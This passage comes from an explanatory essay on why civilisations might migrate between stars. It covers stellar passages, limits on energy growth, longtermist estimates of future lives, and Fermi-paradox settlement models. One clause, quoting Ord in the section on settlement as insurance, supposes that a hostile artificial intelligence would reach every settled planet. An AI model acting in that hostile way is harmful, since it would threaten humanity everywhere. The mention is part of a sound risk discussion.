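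These pairs may also break up. A dying star may receive a kick, which could free a companion that orbits at only 1 kilometre per second. Migrants who had already moved to the companion would hardly notice, but astronomers would find it harder to recognise their new home. Hansen and Zuckerman recommend searching red and K dwarfs that orbit white dwarfs, and such kicks would have removed some of the best candidates from that group.

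### How many civilisations would have moved?

If civilisations move when their stars age, some existing civilisations should now live around a star other than their first. Hansen and Zuckerman estimate that share at 30 or 72 per cent, depending on the assumption used.

Both estimates start from a count of stars near the Sun, where every 1,000 cubic parsecs contain about 4.5 G stars and about 5 white dwarfs, up to 2 of which were once G stars. An unknown fraction β of all G stars produces a civilisation that is able to migrate. Each such civilisation is either still at its G star or, if that star has become a white dwarf, has moved to a lighter star. β multiplies the number of civilisations in both groups, so it cancels out of the share that has moved.

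| Where the civilisation lives | Number per 1,000 cubic parsecs (× β), all G stars counted | Number (× β), only the last 18% of the habitable period counted |
|---|---|---|
| Original star, single | 2.5 | 0.45 |
| Original star, in a wide pair | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| A passing star, after the move | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| A companion star, after the move | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Share that has moved | 30% | 72% |

The lower estimate treats a G star as inhabited by a technological civilisation from the moment it forms. That inflates the number still at home. The higher one takes the Earth as typical. Its civilisation appeared after about 4.7 billion of the 5.7 billion years for which the planet will be habitable, so only the last 18 per cent of each G star's habitable period counts. The white dwarfs do not change, since all of them are old enough. (The 0.03 in the table should be 0.07, because the paper multiplies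 the wrong density by 18 per cent. With the right one, the share is 71 per cent.)

The most important assumption in both columns is that every civilisation that could move did so and has survived ever since, for up to several billion years. If only one in ten managed this, the higher estimate would fall from 71 to about 20 per cent, and if only one in a hundred did, to about 2 per cent. The count also leaves out civilisations that stayed with the white dwarf, as Gertz expects them to, and those that began around a K dwarf or red dwarf and have never had to move. Including them would lower the migrants' share.

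Hansen and Zuckerman also suggest that two inhabited systems might lie within 10 parsecs of the Sun, at least one of them around a lighter star. They set β at 0.3 for this estimate, which is also their optimistic figure for the share of G stars with a habitable planet, so every habitable planet of a G star would have to produce a civilisation capable of interstellar migration. The 30 and 72 per cent figures do not depend on this assumption.

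### Looking for a migration

If civilisations migrate only when two stars pass close together, astronomers can focus their search for extraterrestrial technology on pairs that are doing so now. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect civilisations, includes this among current proposals. Astronomers might detect the migrants by their radio or laser signals, possibly from the space between the stars, or by the waste heat of large-scale industry.

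Such pairs are rare and hard to recognise. A passage within 2,000 AU lasts about 400 years and happens once in 700 million years, so a given star spends less than a millionth of its life in one. Hansen and Zuckerman calculate that astronomers would have to examine two million G stars, out to about 500 parsecs, to find one. Those stars would include some 100,000 ordinary wide binaries, which look much the same in a single picture. Astronomers could tell the two apart by their motion, because stars that pass by chance move tens of times faster relative to each other than the stars in a wide binary.

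Bradley Hansen then made the search himself in *Unbound Close Stellar Encounters in the Solar Neighborhood* (2021), with a looser limit of 10,000 AU and only within 100 parsecs. He picked out 446 pairs from Gaia data that looked close together on the sky and were moving too fast to be in orbit. The pairs may not be as close as they look, because Gaia measures a star's distance much less precisely than its position on the sky. For HD 157393, one of the brighter stars on the list, the distance is uncertain by about 0.2 parsecs, or 40,000 AU, which is four times Hansen's limit. Most of the stars also had no measured speed along the line of sight.

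Hansen dealt with this by simulating ten million possible paths for each pair and keeping the pairs with a reasonable chance of a close passage. That left 132. He expects only about one in ten of them to come within 10,000 AU. This fits what one would predict, since multiplying the density of stars by the volume of a sphere of that radius gives about ten such pairs within 100 parsecs at any moment. (Hansen gets nine, from a formula that leaves out a factor of π and counts each pair twice, errors that roughly cancel.)

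An unseen companion also makes its star wobble, which can make a bound pair look like two unrelated stars passing each other. Of 67 suspicious pairs that Hansen checked, 56 showed signs of this. A civilisation whose own star has a companion has no need of a passing star, because it could move to the companion instead. Half of the 16 pairs that include a Sun-like star seem to have such a companion, and Hansen recommends eight single stars as the best targets.

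One of them, HD 87978, fits the hypothesis closely. It is a Sun-like star 41 parsecs away that is just starting to leave the main sequence. Hansen gives it a 20 per cent chance of another star passing within 10,000 AU, the highest among the Sun-like stars, with the closest approach about 15,000 years from now. If it has inhabitants, they might be preparing to leave. But the passing star may itself be a close pair, which would make its path less certain.

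An infrared excess alone would be weak evidence of a civilisation, because dust and waste heat both show up in the infrared. Passing stars stir up each other's comets, and Hansen and Zuckerman expect extra dust and infalling comets in such systems even if nobody lives there.

Gaia's fourth data release came out on 2 December 2026 and contains, for the first time, all the individual measurements of about 2.8 billion objects, according to the Max Planck Institute for Astronomy's *A Bonanza for Astronomy* (2026). A star's wobble is much clearer in individual measurements than in an average, so astronomers should now be able to remove many of the false pairs from Hansen's list.

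## A civilisation whose energy use keeps growing

The deadlines discussed so far come from ageing stars, and the Earth's is about a billion years away. A civilisation whose energy use grew steadily would reach the limit of what one star can supply within a few thousand years, while the star was still on the main sequence.

### How long growth can last

People now use about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If that grows by 1 per cent a year, the time it takes to reach any higher power P is

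t = ln(P / 2 × 10¹³) / ln 1.01 years.

The sunlight striking the Earth carries 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, about 8,700 times present energy use. If energy use grew by 1% a year, it would match all of that sunlight in about 910 years (ln 8,700 ÷ ln 1.01).

| Limit | Power (watts) | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight striking the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 910 | 460 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 3,070 | 1,540 |
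| The light of the whole galaxy (about 20 billion Suns) | 8 × 10³⁶ | 5,460 | 2,740 |

If energy use grows by 1 per cent a year, it doubles every 70 years. A civilisation using as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth would need the Sun's entire output, about two billion times as much, some 2,200 years later. A second star like the Sun would then meet its growing needs for another 70 years. Dutil and Dumas (2007), in *Sustainability*, assumed growth of 2 per cent, roughly the average since 1800, and calculated 466, 1,533 and 2,729 years for the three limits.

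Steady growth in energy use would exhaust even large stores of fuel quickly. By Harry's count, the giant planets hold enough fusion fuel to replace the Earth's sunlight for 9.1 quadrillion years. A civilisation that started at today's level of energy use and increased it by 1 per cent a year would use up that fuel in about 4,100 years. If its energy use instead took a billion years to reach the Sun's whole output, the growth rate would be only about three parts in 100 million a year.

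### Would other stars help?

If a civilisation already using the Sun's entire output increased its energy use by 1 per cent a year, the galaxy's light could meet its needs for only another 2,400 years. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, so no ship could reach most of the stars within 2,400 years. Growth at the same rate for 100,000 years would multiply energy use by 10⁴³².

Suppose a civilisation starts expanding in every direction at the speed of light on the day it uses up the Sun's output. The number of stars within its reach would grow with the cube of the time, t, since it set out, so its energy supply would grow by a fraction 3/t each year. After 300 years, supply would be growing more slowly than demand, which grows by 1 per cent a year. With 0.1 stars per cubic parsec, demand would overtake supply after about 1,800 years, even if every star were as bright as the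 Sun. With slower ships, supply would never catch up with demand. At 1 per cent of the speed of light, the first ships would reach Proxima Centauri after about 420 years, when demand would already be 68 times the Sun's output.

Leaving earlier would postpone the shortfall, but even a civilisation that already held every star in the galaxy would gain only those 2,400 years. Interstellar travel can greatly increase the energy a civilisation eventually has, but its energy use must stop growing at a constant percentage whether or not it leaves its star.

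### Heat on the home planet

On a planet, trouble starts before energy use matches the sunlight, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much of this heat an Earth-like planet can take. In their model, the planet's surface gives off as much heat as it receives:

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴.

S is the starlight arriving per square metre (1,360 watts for the Earth), A is the share that the planet reflects (0.3), and Q is the waste heat per square metre. T is the surface temperature, σ is a physical constant, and τ describes how easily heat escapes through the air. The 4 is there because a sphere has four times the area of the disc it presents to its star. If T₀ is the temperature without waste heat, the warming ΔT is given by

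ΔT/T₀ = [1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S)]^(1/4) − 1.

Waste heat is now about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases that people have added. Balbi and Lingam chose two danger levels, a warming of about 6 degrees, which might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide, and one of about 42 degrees, which would bring on a moist greenhouse. By their formula, waste heat would have to reach 20 watts per square metre to cause the first and 172 to cause the second. If it grew by 1 per cent a year from today's level, it would reach these amounts in about 630 and 840 years respectively. At 2 per cent, it would take about half as long.

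The simple model probably understates the warming because it leaves out changes in the air, such as extra water vapour. When Balbi and Lingam tested it against climate simulations of industrial regions in 2100, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The gap is wider for larger changes. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's three-dimensional model, 4.4 per cent more sunlight warms the Earth by 8 degrees, while the simple model gives 3. Such errors matter less than they seem to because growth is exponential. Doubling the planet's sensitivity would bring the dates forward by only about 70 years, and cutting waste heat to a tenth would delay them by only about 230 years.

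Solar power heats the planet less, since the planet would absorb most of that energy anyway. But dark panels also absorb light that the ground would have reflected, and perfectly black ones add heat equal to 30 per cent of the power they collect. Covering the whole Earth with them would warm it by about 27 degrees, and growth would then stop because there would be no more sunlight to collect.

A civilisation could also offset the waste heat with a sunshade. Even if the shade blocked all sunlight, as Harry proposes for other reasons, the Earth could radiate only about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts at its present temperature. Growing energy use would reach that level in about 880 years.

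One of Balbi and Lingam's results looks wrong. They put the highest level that a civilisation on one planet can reach at 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use:

K = 0.1 × log₁₀(P / 10⁶ watts).

Humanity is now at 0.73 on the Kardashev scale. A civilisation at 0.9 would use 10¹⁵ watts, or 2 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is less than greenhouse gases already add, and too little to make a planet lose its oceans. The figures fit a calculation that measured starlight in multiples of the Earth's sunlight instead of the watts per square metre the formula needs. Using the correct units and Schröder and Smith's cautious habitable zone gives a ceiling of about 1.16.

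The same error seems to affect their upper limit for any planet, which assumes that the planet starts at the cold outer edge of the zone. They give less than 1,000 years from the start of industrial growth at 1 per cent, but the corrected figure is about 1,300. Their limit of about a thousand years still holds for a planet that starts out as warm as the Earth.

### Collapse, levelling off, or industry in space

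Balbi and Lingam see three possible outcomes. In one, a civilisation keeps growing until it makes its planet uninhabitable and dies out, within about 1,000 years.

A civilisation's energy use may instead stop growing, or shrink. Slower growth delays the limit in proportion, so at 0.1 per cent a year the 6-degree level is about 6,300 years away, but only an end to growth avoids it. Balbi and Lingam add that a collapse short of extinction could give the survivors more time by cutting energy use. They also cite ten scenarios for the Earth's technology in a thousand years, five of which have no growth.

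The third possibility is to move industry into space, where it can shed heat over a much larger area. This has to happen inside the home system because the alternatives would take too long. Balbi and Lingam estimate that heat becomes a problem on the home planet within about 1,000 years, while making another planet habitable could take up to 100,000 years and reaching a neighbouring star with chemical rockets would take about 100,000. Space industry could let growth of 1 per cent continue for some 2,000 years more, until the civilisation used the Sun's whole output. They caution that growth in space may also stall, and that a civilisation might then have to level off.

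Dutil and Dumas expect the first crisis even sooner. They set the climate limit at 1 watt of waste heat per square metre, or 127 terawatts in total by their calculation, and expect us to reach it within a century if energy use grows by 2 per cent a year. But they multiplied by the area of the Earth's disc instead of its whole surface, which is four times as large. The limit should be about 510 terawatts, which would take some 170 years to reach from their starting point of 17 terawatts. They also point out that deuterium is the only fuel that could power a civilisation for a billion years.

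Dutil and Dumas doubt that most civilisations would level off their energy use. In simple economic models of a population living on a renewable resource, the population dies out, swings up and down, or settles at a steady level. It escapes the trap only if institutions restrict use of the resource. Better technology may not help, because cheaper energy encourages people to use more of it.

Their example of success is Tikopia, a small Pacific island that people have lived on for three thousand years. After early settlers cleared forests and depleted the fish, the islanders changed their farming, got rid of their pigs and held the population at about 1,300. They did this partly through infanticide and by allowing only first-born sons to have children. Tikopia shows that a society can stop growing and last, although one island of that size is weak evidence about a technological civilisation.

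Dutil and Dumas conclude that most civilisations probably last only a few hundred years. This does not follow from their growth figures, because a limit on growth ends a civilisation only if the civilisation fails to stop growing in time. A civilisation that stopped would not need another star until its own grew old.

### Counting future lives

Writers on the long-term future also use these limits to argue that if one planet or star can support only so many people, the number who will ever live depends largely on how widely people settle.

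Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. It has about 10¹³ stars, and Bostrom assumed that each could support 10¹⁰ people, a little more than Earth's current population. That makes 10²³ people at a time. If each lives for a century, every second of delay in settling the region prevents more than 10¹³ possible lives.

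Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than expanding quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny share of the potential value, while extinction loses all of it. He estimates that cutting the risk of a permanent catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, estimated the number of future lives for different extents of settlement by multiplying a duration by a population. People on the Earth might last a million years, a conservative figure based on natural hazards and the lifespans of similar species, with 11 billion lives per century. For the Solar System, Newberry multiplied that population by two billion, the ratio of the Sun's output to the sunlight reaching the Earth, and used a duration of 2.5 billion years,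 halfway between a million years and the end of the Sun's main sequence. For the galaxy, the duration is 2.5 trillion years, based on when stars will largely stop forming.

| Extent of settlement | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total lives | Total if minds can run on computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
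| Milky Way | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

The figure of 10²⁵ lives per century for the Milky Way is too low by Newberry's method. Multiplying the Solar System's 2 × 10¹⁹ lives per century by 100 billion stars gives 2 × 10³⁰, which raises the total number of lives to 5 × 10⁴⁰. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, and allowing for the galaxy's actual light reduces that total to about 10⁴⁰. Newberry's figure for minds on computers does use the full number of stars.

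Settling the Solar System multiplies the number of future lives by about five trillion. Using more sunlight accounts for a factor of two billion, and lasting longer accounts for a factor of 2,500. Most of the gain would come from using the Sun's light, which a civilisation could do without visiting another star.

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) use Newberry's scenarios, including the low figure for the galaxy. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions is their effect on the far future. They estimate that the future holds at least 10²⁴ lives on average over all the possibilities. The largest scenario dominates any such average, so even a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the galaxy adds 10³² lives. Their estimate does not depend on settling the galaxy, however, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of filling the Solar System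 would add 10²⁴ lives by itself.

The choice of scenario can determine what is worth paying for. Greaves and MacAskill compare asteroid detection with mosquito nets, which save about 0.025 lives per $100. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves about 300,000 future lives on average. If people stay on the Earth and the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, it saves 0.00003, far fewer than the nets. Critics object to basing such decisions on small chances of enormous futures, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case may depend on doing so.

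The totals also depend on whether people who might never exist count. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, explains that on a strict "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. On this view, failing to create trillions of happy people would be no loss.

A more practical weakness is that the large totals depend on the risk of extinction soon falling to a very low level and staying there. If the risk is a constant r per century, the average number of further centuries is (1 − r)/r. For that average to reach the Solar System's 25 million centuries, the risk must be about one in 25 million per century. Newberry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a roughly 17 per cent risk of catastrophe in the next century. If that rate continued, people could expect about five more centuries.

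### Settlement as insurance

Some writers expect settlement to reduce the risk of extinction, because a disaster that destroyed one world would leave the others. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the critic Phil Torres, makes the strongest version of this claim. *Security Among The Stars* (2022) examines the main dangers in turn and argues more cautiously that settlement could lower the risk at a manageable cost if people do it well. Gottlieb argues that if the future is worth as much as these totals suggest, and settlement makes it noticeably safer, then settlement is also worth an enormous amount.

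The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that settlement would lower the risk enough. A second home protects most easily against natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, but they are a small part of the danger. Newberry's natural lifespan of a million years implies a natural risk of about 0.01 per cent per century, less than a thousandth of Ord's 17 per cent. The rest of the risk comes from things people do or make, and many of those could spread from one world to another.

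Ord himself writes that disease, war and tyranny are "correlated across different planets", and that a hostile artificial intelligence would probably reach them all. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that dangerous information can harm only those who receive it. Some settlers would leave to get away from everyone else and would refuse contact. If there were enough settlements, only a few would have to survive for humanity to have a long future.

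Readers of the essay raised two good objections. One was that an attacker could send an automated probe, which needs no one to listen, and current spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. The other was that settlements would depend on advanced technology to survive, and perhaps on supplies from Earth, so they could die out if isolated. Another reader argued that every new settlement is one more place where somebody might build a weapon that destroys all the others.

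To show how much these points matter, the table gives the chance of losing every home in the same century in three cases. In all three, each home has a 1 per cent chance per century of being destroyed by a disaster of its own. The first case has no other danger. The second adds a 0.1 per cent chance per century of a disaster that strikes all homes at once. The third instead adds, for each home, a 0.01 per cent chance per century that it starts something that destroys them all. The percentages are only illustrations.

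| Number of homes | Separate disasters only | With a shared disaster | With a danger from each home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 0.1% | 1% |

The second home provides most of the benefit in every case. Once there are three, nearly all the remaining danger is the danger they all share, which more homes cannot reduce. A hundred homes are no safer than one if every home is also a source of danger.

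The first few homes could all be in the Solar System. When a reader pointed out how far off interstellar settlement is, a reply defending the essay argued that ten settlements around the Sun would already give a reasonable chance that some would cut themselves off. A plague or an asteroid strike on Earth would not affect a self-sufficient habitat near Saturn or one near another star, though a radio message could reach both.

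Another star mainly adds distance. An attacker travelling at 40 kilometres per second would take less than four years to reach Neptune but about 32,000 years to reach Proxima Centauri. Another star would also protect against the few natural events that could affect the whole Solar System, such as a nearby supernova or a gamma-ray burst (an intense flash of radiation from a distant explosion). Newberry considers these too unlikely to change the estimates. Newberry also lists vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the nature of space that would destroy everything it reached. Physicists put its chance at one in 10 million per century at most, and moving to a neighbouring star would not protect against it.

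## From escaping a dying star to settling the galaxy

A civilisation that moves to a red dwarf may not need to move again for trillions of years. The last step of the argument from stellar evolution is that the civilisation keeps founding new homes anyway, until it has spread through the galaxy. Arguments about the absence of extraterrestrials depend on this step, because if every civilisation moved only once, hardly any star would ever receive visitors.

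### Hart's million years

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. The question became a paradox later, when others explained why extraterrestrials ought to be here. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, credits David Viewing with making this argument first, in 1975. Planets are common, life appeared early in the Earth's history, and the average rocky planet in the galaxy is about 7 billion years old. If technology usually takes as long to evolve as it did here, the average civilisation should have a 2.5-billion-year head start on us.

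The best-known version, Hart's *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), appeared in the same year. Hart began with the fact that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now, which he called "Fact A". He considered four explanations: they cannot travel that far, they do not want to come, they have not had time, or they came and left. He found all four inadequate and concluded that we are very probably the only intelligent beings in the galaxy.

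Hart worked out the fuel needed for a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light. The ship's kinetic energy is equivalent to about 0.5% of its mass, and fusing hydrogen releases energy equivalent to 0.7% of the fuel's mass. If a third of that energy goes into the ship's motion, each tonne of ship needs 2.14 tonnes of hydrogen to get up to speed. The ship must also carry the fuel for stopping, so the total mass at departure is 3.14 × 3.14, or about 9.9 tonnes for each tonne that arrives, which Hart considered modest. The journey to Sirius would take 88 years, which he expected travellers to manage through suspended animation, longer lives or several generations on board.

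To examine whether other civilisations have lacked the time to reach us, he imagined that people on Earth sent expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, and that each colony later did the same. Without pauses between voyages, the frontier would move outwards at a tenth of the speed of light and cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that time. Any civilisation that set out more than two million years ago should therefore have reached us by now. The galaxy is about 5,000 times as old as that, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if another civilisation had become able to travel between stars only within the last two million years.

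Hart's reply to the idea that nobody wants to come is the most influential part of the paper. A civilisation might prefer contemplation to travel for a thousand years, but it could change its mind in the next thousand. For the idea to hold, every other civilisation would also have to stay at home throughout its history. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner makes the same point in *Extraterrestrials* (1995), a collection that Zuckerman edited with Hart. If a billion planets in the galaxy developed life long ago, a reason for staying at home has to apply to all of them. Ronald Bracewell, in the same book, compares the galaxy with the Earth, where people walked from Africa to California in far less time than intelligence would have taken to evolve separately in California.

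Newman and Sagan (1978) objected in *Galactic Civilizations* that Hart had confused the speed of a ship with the speed of a frontier. A new colony may need centuries or much longer before it can launch its own ships, so the frontier may advance more slowly than the ships travel. Newman and Sagan used equations from population biology that describe how animals such as muskrats spread across a landscape, and assumed that mainly crowded planets send out colonists. With slow population growth, colonists from the nearest other civilisation could have reached the Earth only if that civilisation had lasted more than 30 million years. With no growth, it would have needed 13 billion years, almost the age of the universe.

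Eric Jones, of the Los Alamos laboratory, used a model similar to Newman and Sagan's but got a much faster frontier. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2020) reports that it moved at 6 per cent of the speed of the ships. With Hart's ships, the frontier would cross 100,000 light years in about 17 million years. The models differ mostly because Newman and Sagan chose lower rates of population growth, with good reason, since any society that lasts must stop growing. But both models treat crowding as the motive for leaving, and sending a few people to another star does almost nothing to relieve it. Jones's *Where Are They?* (1985) suggests a simpler motive, that some people would like to go. When he talked about one-way voyages to the stars, someone would usually ask who would want to go, and someone else would volunteer.

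### Zuckerman's argument from dying stars

Frank Drake, the radio astronomer who devised the standard equation for estimating the number of civilisations, thought that interstellar rockets would never be worth their cost. If so, the galaxy could hold many civilisations that all stay home and communicate only by radio. In *Stellar Evolution* (1985), Zuckerman replied to Drake that a dying star makes the cost irrelevant, so if civilisations are numerous, mass migration is "not only likely but inevitable".

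Zuckerman wrote the Drake equation in its shortest form,

N = a × L,

where N is the number of civilisations in the galaxy now, a is the number that arise each year, and L is how long they last on average. From this he reasoned as follows.

1. If N is large, L must be at least millions of years.
2. A civilisation that has lasted for millions of years will not then die out, so it will still exist when its star leaves the main sequence.
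3. Many Sun-like stars have already died, so many civilisations have faced this crisis.
4. A white dwarf is at least 1,000 times dimmer than the star it came from and can support only a tiny part of the old population, so the rest must leave.
5. They will settle so many stars that the galaxy should now be full of them.

The first step depends on how often civilisations arise, because a large number of them implies long lives only if new ones are rare. For N = 100,000, Zuckerman used a birth rate of one every 25,000 years, which requires an average lifetime of 2.5 billion years. But he also quoted estimates as high as 300 a year, and at that rate each civilisation would need to last only about 330 years. In Crawford's optimistic case, one new civilisation arises every year. If each lasted 1,000 years, there would be 1,000 in the galaxy now, and about ten billion would already have died out.

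Zuckerman supported the second step by calling the alternative "inconceivable". Suppose instead that civilisations face a constant yearly risk of extinction and last a million years on average. The chance of one lasting a billion years is then e^(−1,000), or effectively zero. Even a 1 per cent chance would require an average lifetime of 217 million years. Zuckerman's argument works only if the risk falls almost to nothing as a civilisation ages. The risk might fall that far if a civilisation spread over many independent habitats, but the existence of many civilisations does not imply that it would.

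The evidence for the third step is better. Zuckerman left out stars above 1.26 solar masses, which die too soon for a civilisation to evolve, and stars below one solar mass, which have not had time to die. About 700 million stars between those limits have already left the main sequence, and he estimated that these stars had hosted 1 to 10 per cent as many civilisations as exist today. If 100,000 civilisations exist today, 1,000 to 10,000 have outlived their stars.

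The fourth step is weak because Zuckerman imagined a civilisation that already lives in many millions of space colonies and could follow the habitable zone as its star changed. A white dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's luminosity still gives off about 19 billion times as much power as people use today. That would be too little only for a civilisation that had grown to use a large part of its star's light.

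Zuckerman calculated that the Sun passes within 100 light years of about a million stars during each 250-million-year orbit of the galaxy. Hansen and Zuckerman's later formula for stellar passages gives 3.6 million, so his figure is, if anything, too low. He supposed that colonists from each dying star would settle at least a million systems. At a million each, 10,000 civilisations would settle ten billion systems, or 5 per cent of the 200 billion stars in his count. He concluded that they may well have filled the galaxy completely, but they could have done so only if their colonies sent out colonies of their own.

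A civilisation does not have to settle a million other stars to survive the death of its own. When Hansen and Zuckerman asked in 2021 how little travel survival requires, the distance fell from 100 light years to 1,500 AU, about 4,000 times less, and the number of destinations fell from a million to one.

### How fast a patient civilisation could multiply

Suppose that a civilisation does not stop after one move, but takes every good opportunity to found a new home. Another star comes within 2,000 AU of a given system about once every 700 million years. If every settled system founds one new system at each passage, and none ever dies out, the number of settled systems doubles every 700 million years. Ten billion years contain about 14 such doublings, so one civilisation would grow to

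2^(10,000/700) ≈ 20,000 systems.

The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, so no more than one in five million would be settled. Hansen and Zuckerman expect the stars' own movements to carry the settled systems apart, leaving them scattered at random and hard to trace back to the original star.

Even 20,000 systems is a high estimate. If a civilisation takes as long to evolve as ours did, it could have begun to multiply only about five billion years ago, which leaves time for seven doublings, or about 140 systems.

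The result depends very strongly on how far the ships can travel, because the number of passages grows with the square of that distance and each passage doubles the total.

| Range of the ships (AU) | Time between passages (million years) | Doublings in 10 billion years | Settled systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,800 | 3.6 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 700 | 14 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 310 | 32 | 5 billion |
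| 3,200 | 270 | 37 | 100 billion |

A civilisation could settle some 20,000 systems with ships that can cross 2,000 AU, and the whole galaxy with ships that can cross 3,200 AU. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues put the range needed to fill the galaxy at 4,520 AU, because they assume slightly fewer stars and slower ones. At 40 kilometres per second, a 2,000 AU crossing takes about 240 years and a 4,520 AU crossing about 540. It is hard to think of a technology that could make the shorter crossing but never the longer one, so the figure of 20,000 systems in the worked example depends more on which passages the civilisation chooses to use than on what its ships can do.

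Hansen and Zuckerman estimate that stars about 2.2 kiloparsecs from the centre of the galaxy, roughly a quarter of the Sun's distance, are 4.4 times as crowded as they are here. A star there would pass within 2,000 AU of another about every 150 million years. The number of settled stars could then double 65 times in ten billion years, enough to settle every star in the region many times over.

### Settling only the small stars

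Haqq-Misra and Fauchez used the idea of waiting for close stellar passages to reach almost the opposite conclusion from Hansen and Zuckerman. They assume that civilisations arise around stars like the Sun and want to spread as widely as they can, but settle only longer-lived stars. A "Galactic Club" could then occupy every red dwarf or every K dwarf without ever having come here.

Their calculation extends the Drake equation to count colonies. Expansion happens in waves. In each wave a settled system reaches a certain number of new stars, of which only a share are suitable, so the number of new colonies grows from one wave to the next by

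growth per wave = stars reached × share that are suitable.

Expansion can continue indefinitely only if each system founds more than one colony on average. If a civilisation settles only red dwarfs, which make up 73 per cent of stars, a system that reaches two stars per wave founds 1.46 colonies on average, and 62 waves are enough to settle them all. If it settles only K dwarfs, which make up 13 per cent, a system has to reach eight stars per wave to found an average of 1.04 colonies, and settling them all takes 508 waves.

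Haqq-Misra and Fauchez then chose a total time, split it equally between travel and waiting, and calculated how far the ships must be able to go for enough stars to come within range. The last column of the table is the number of waves multiplied by the range in the faster version, which gives the greatest distance settlers could travel from their original star.

| Stars settled | Waves | Range if settled in 2 billion years (light years) | Range if settled in 2 million years (light years) | Furthest reach by ship in 2 million years (light years) |
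|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stars | 35 | 0.22 | 6.9 | 240 |
| All red dwarfs | 62 | 0.29 | 9.2 | 570 |
| All K dwarfs | 508 | 1.7 | 53 | 27,000 |

The slower version differs from the worked example mainly in the range of its ships. For red dwarfs, that range is 0.29 light years (18,500 AU), about nine times the 2,000 AU in the worked example, so a new star comes within reach every eight million years instead of every 700 million. Both calculations assume that colonies never stop founding others, whereas Hansen and Zuckerman's civilisations move only when their survival requires it. A voyage of 0.29 light years at 40 kilometres per second takes about 2,200 years. That would be hard, but reaching Proxima Centauri at the same speed would take 32,000 years.

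The faster version, which Haqq-Misra and Fauchez designed for comparison with Hart, does not work for red dwarfs. Sixty-two voyages of 9.2 light years cover at most 570 light years, and the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across. The formula gives the number of colonies but does not account for where they could be. The slower version avoids this problem because the stars' own movements can mix settled systems through the galaxy over two billion years, but in two million years a star drifts only a few hundred light years. The formula also counts only the stars that arrive during the wait, leaving out the nine or so already within 9.2 light years of any star, or the 1,800 or so within 53. The faster version's ranges of about 10 and 50 light years are therefore not a reliable guide to what rapid settlement would need.

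Haqq-Misra and Fauchez explain Fact A by proposing that settlers prefer other kinds of star. K dwarfs live for 17 to 70 billion years, their light resembles the Sun's, they are calmer than red dwarfs, and planets in their habitable zones need not keep one side permanently facing the star. The preference is sensible, but every settler in the galaxy would have to share it for billions of years, so Hart's objection applies again. Haqq-Misra and Fauchez also note that some might come here to study a planet with life.

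### A settled galaxy with empty regions

Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues wanted a model that did not depend on civilisations' motives. They simulated 10,000 star systems moving at random, with settled systems on one side of the frontier and empty ones on the other. Each settled system sent a ship to the empty system it could reach soonest. Only a fraction of the systems were suitable, because a planet might have the right temperature and still be unusable. They call this possibility the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *Aurora*, in which settlers find such a planet.

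The frontier's speed depended on how many suitable systems lay within a ship's range. When the four nearest were usually within range, settlers could travel from one to the next without waiting, and the frontier moved at nearly the speed of the ships, provided the ships did not take long to build. Near the Sun, this requires a range of about 7 light years if every star is suitable, and about 23 if only 3 per cent are. With shorter ranges, settlers had to wait for a suitable star to drift within range, and the fastest stars carried the frontier forward at about 100 kilometres per second.

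Because stars drift, a settlement frontier would cross the galaxy within about 300 million years, however slow the ships are. Earlier models, including Newman and Sagan's, missed this effect because they kept the stars still. Settling the remaining systems behind the frontier takes longer if the ships have a very short range, but ships that can cross a few thousand AU have had enough time for that too. These results strengthen Hart's argument because it no longer requires ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

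The paper's argument against Hart comes from letting settlements die. If a settled system founds a new one every T_l years, when there are empty systems to be found, and lasts T_s years, the share X of suitable systems that are settled levels off at

X = 1 − T_l/T_s.

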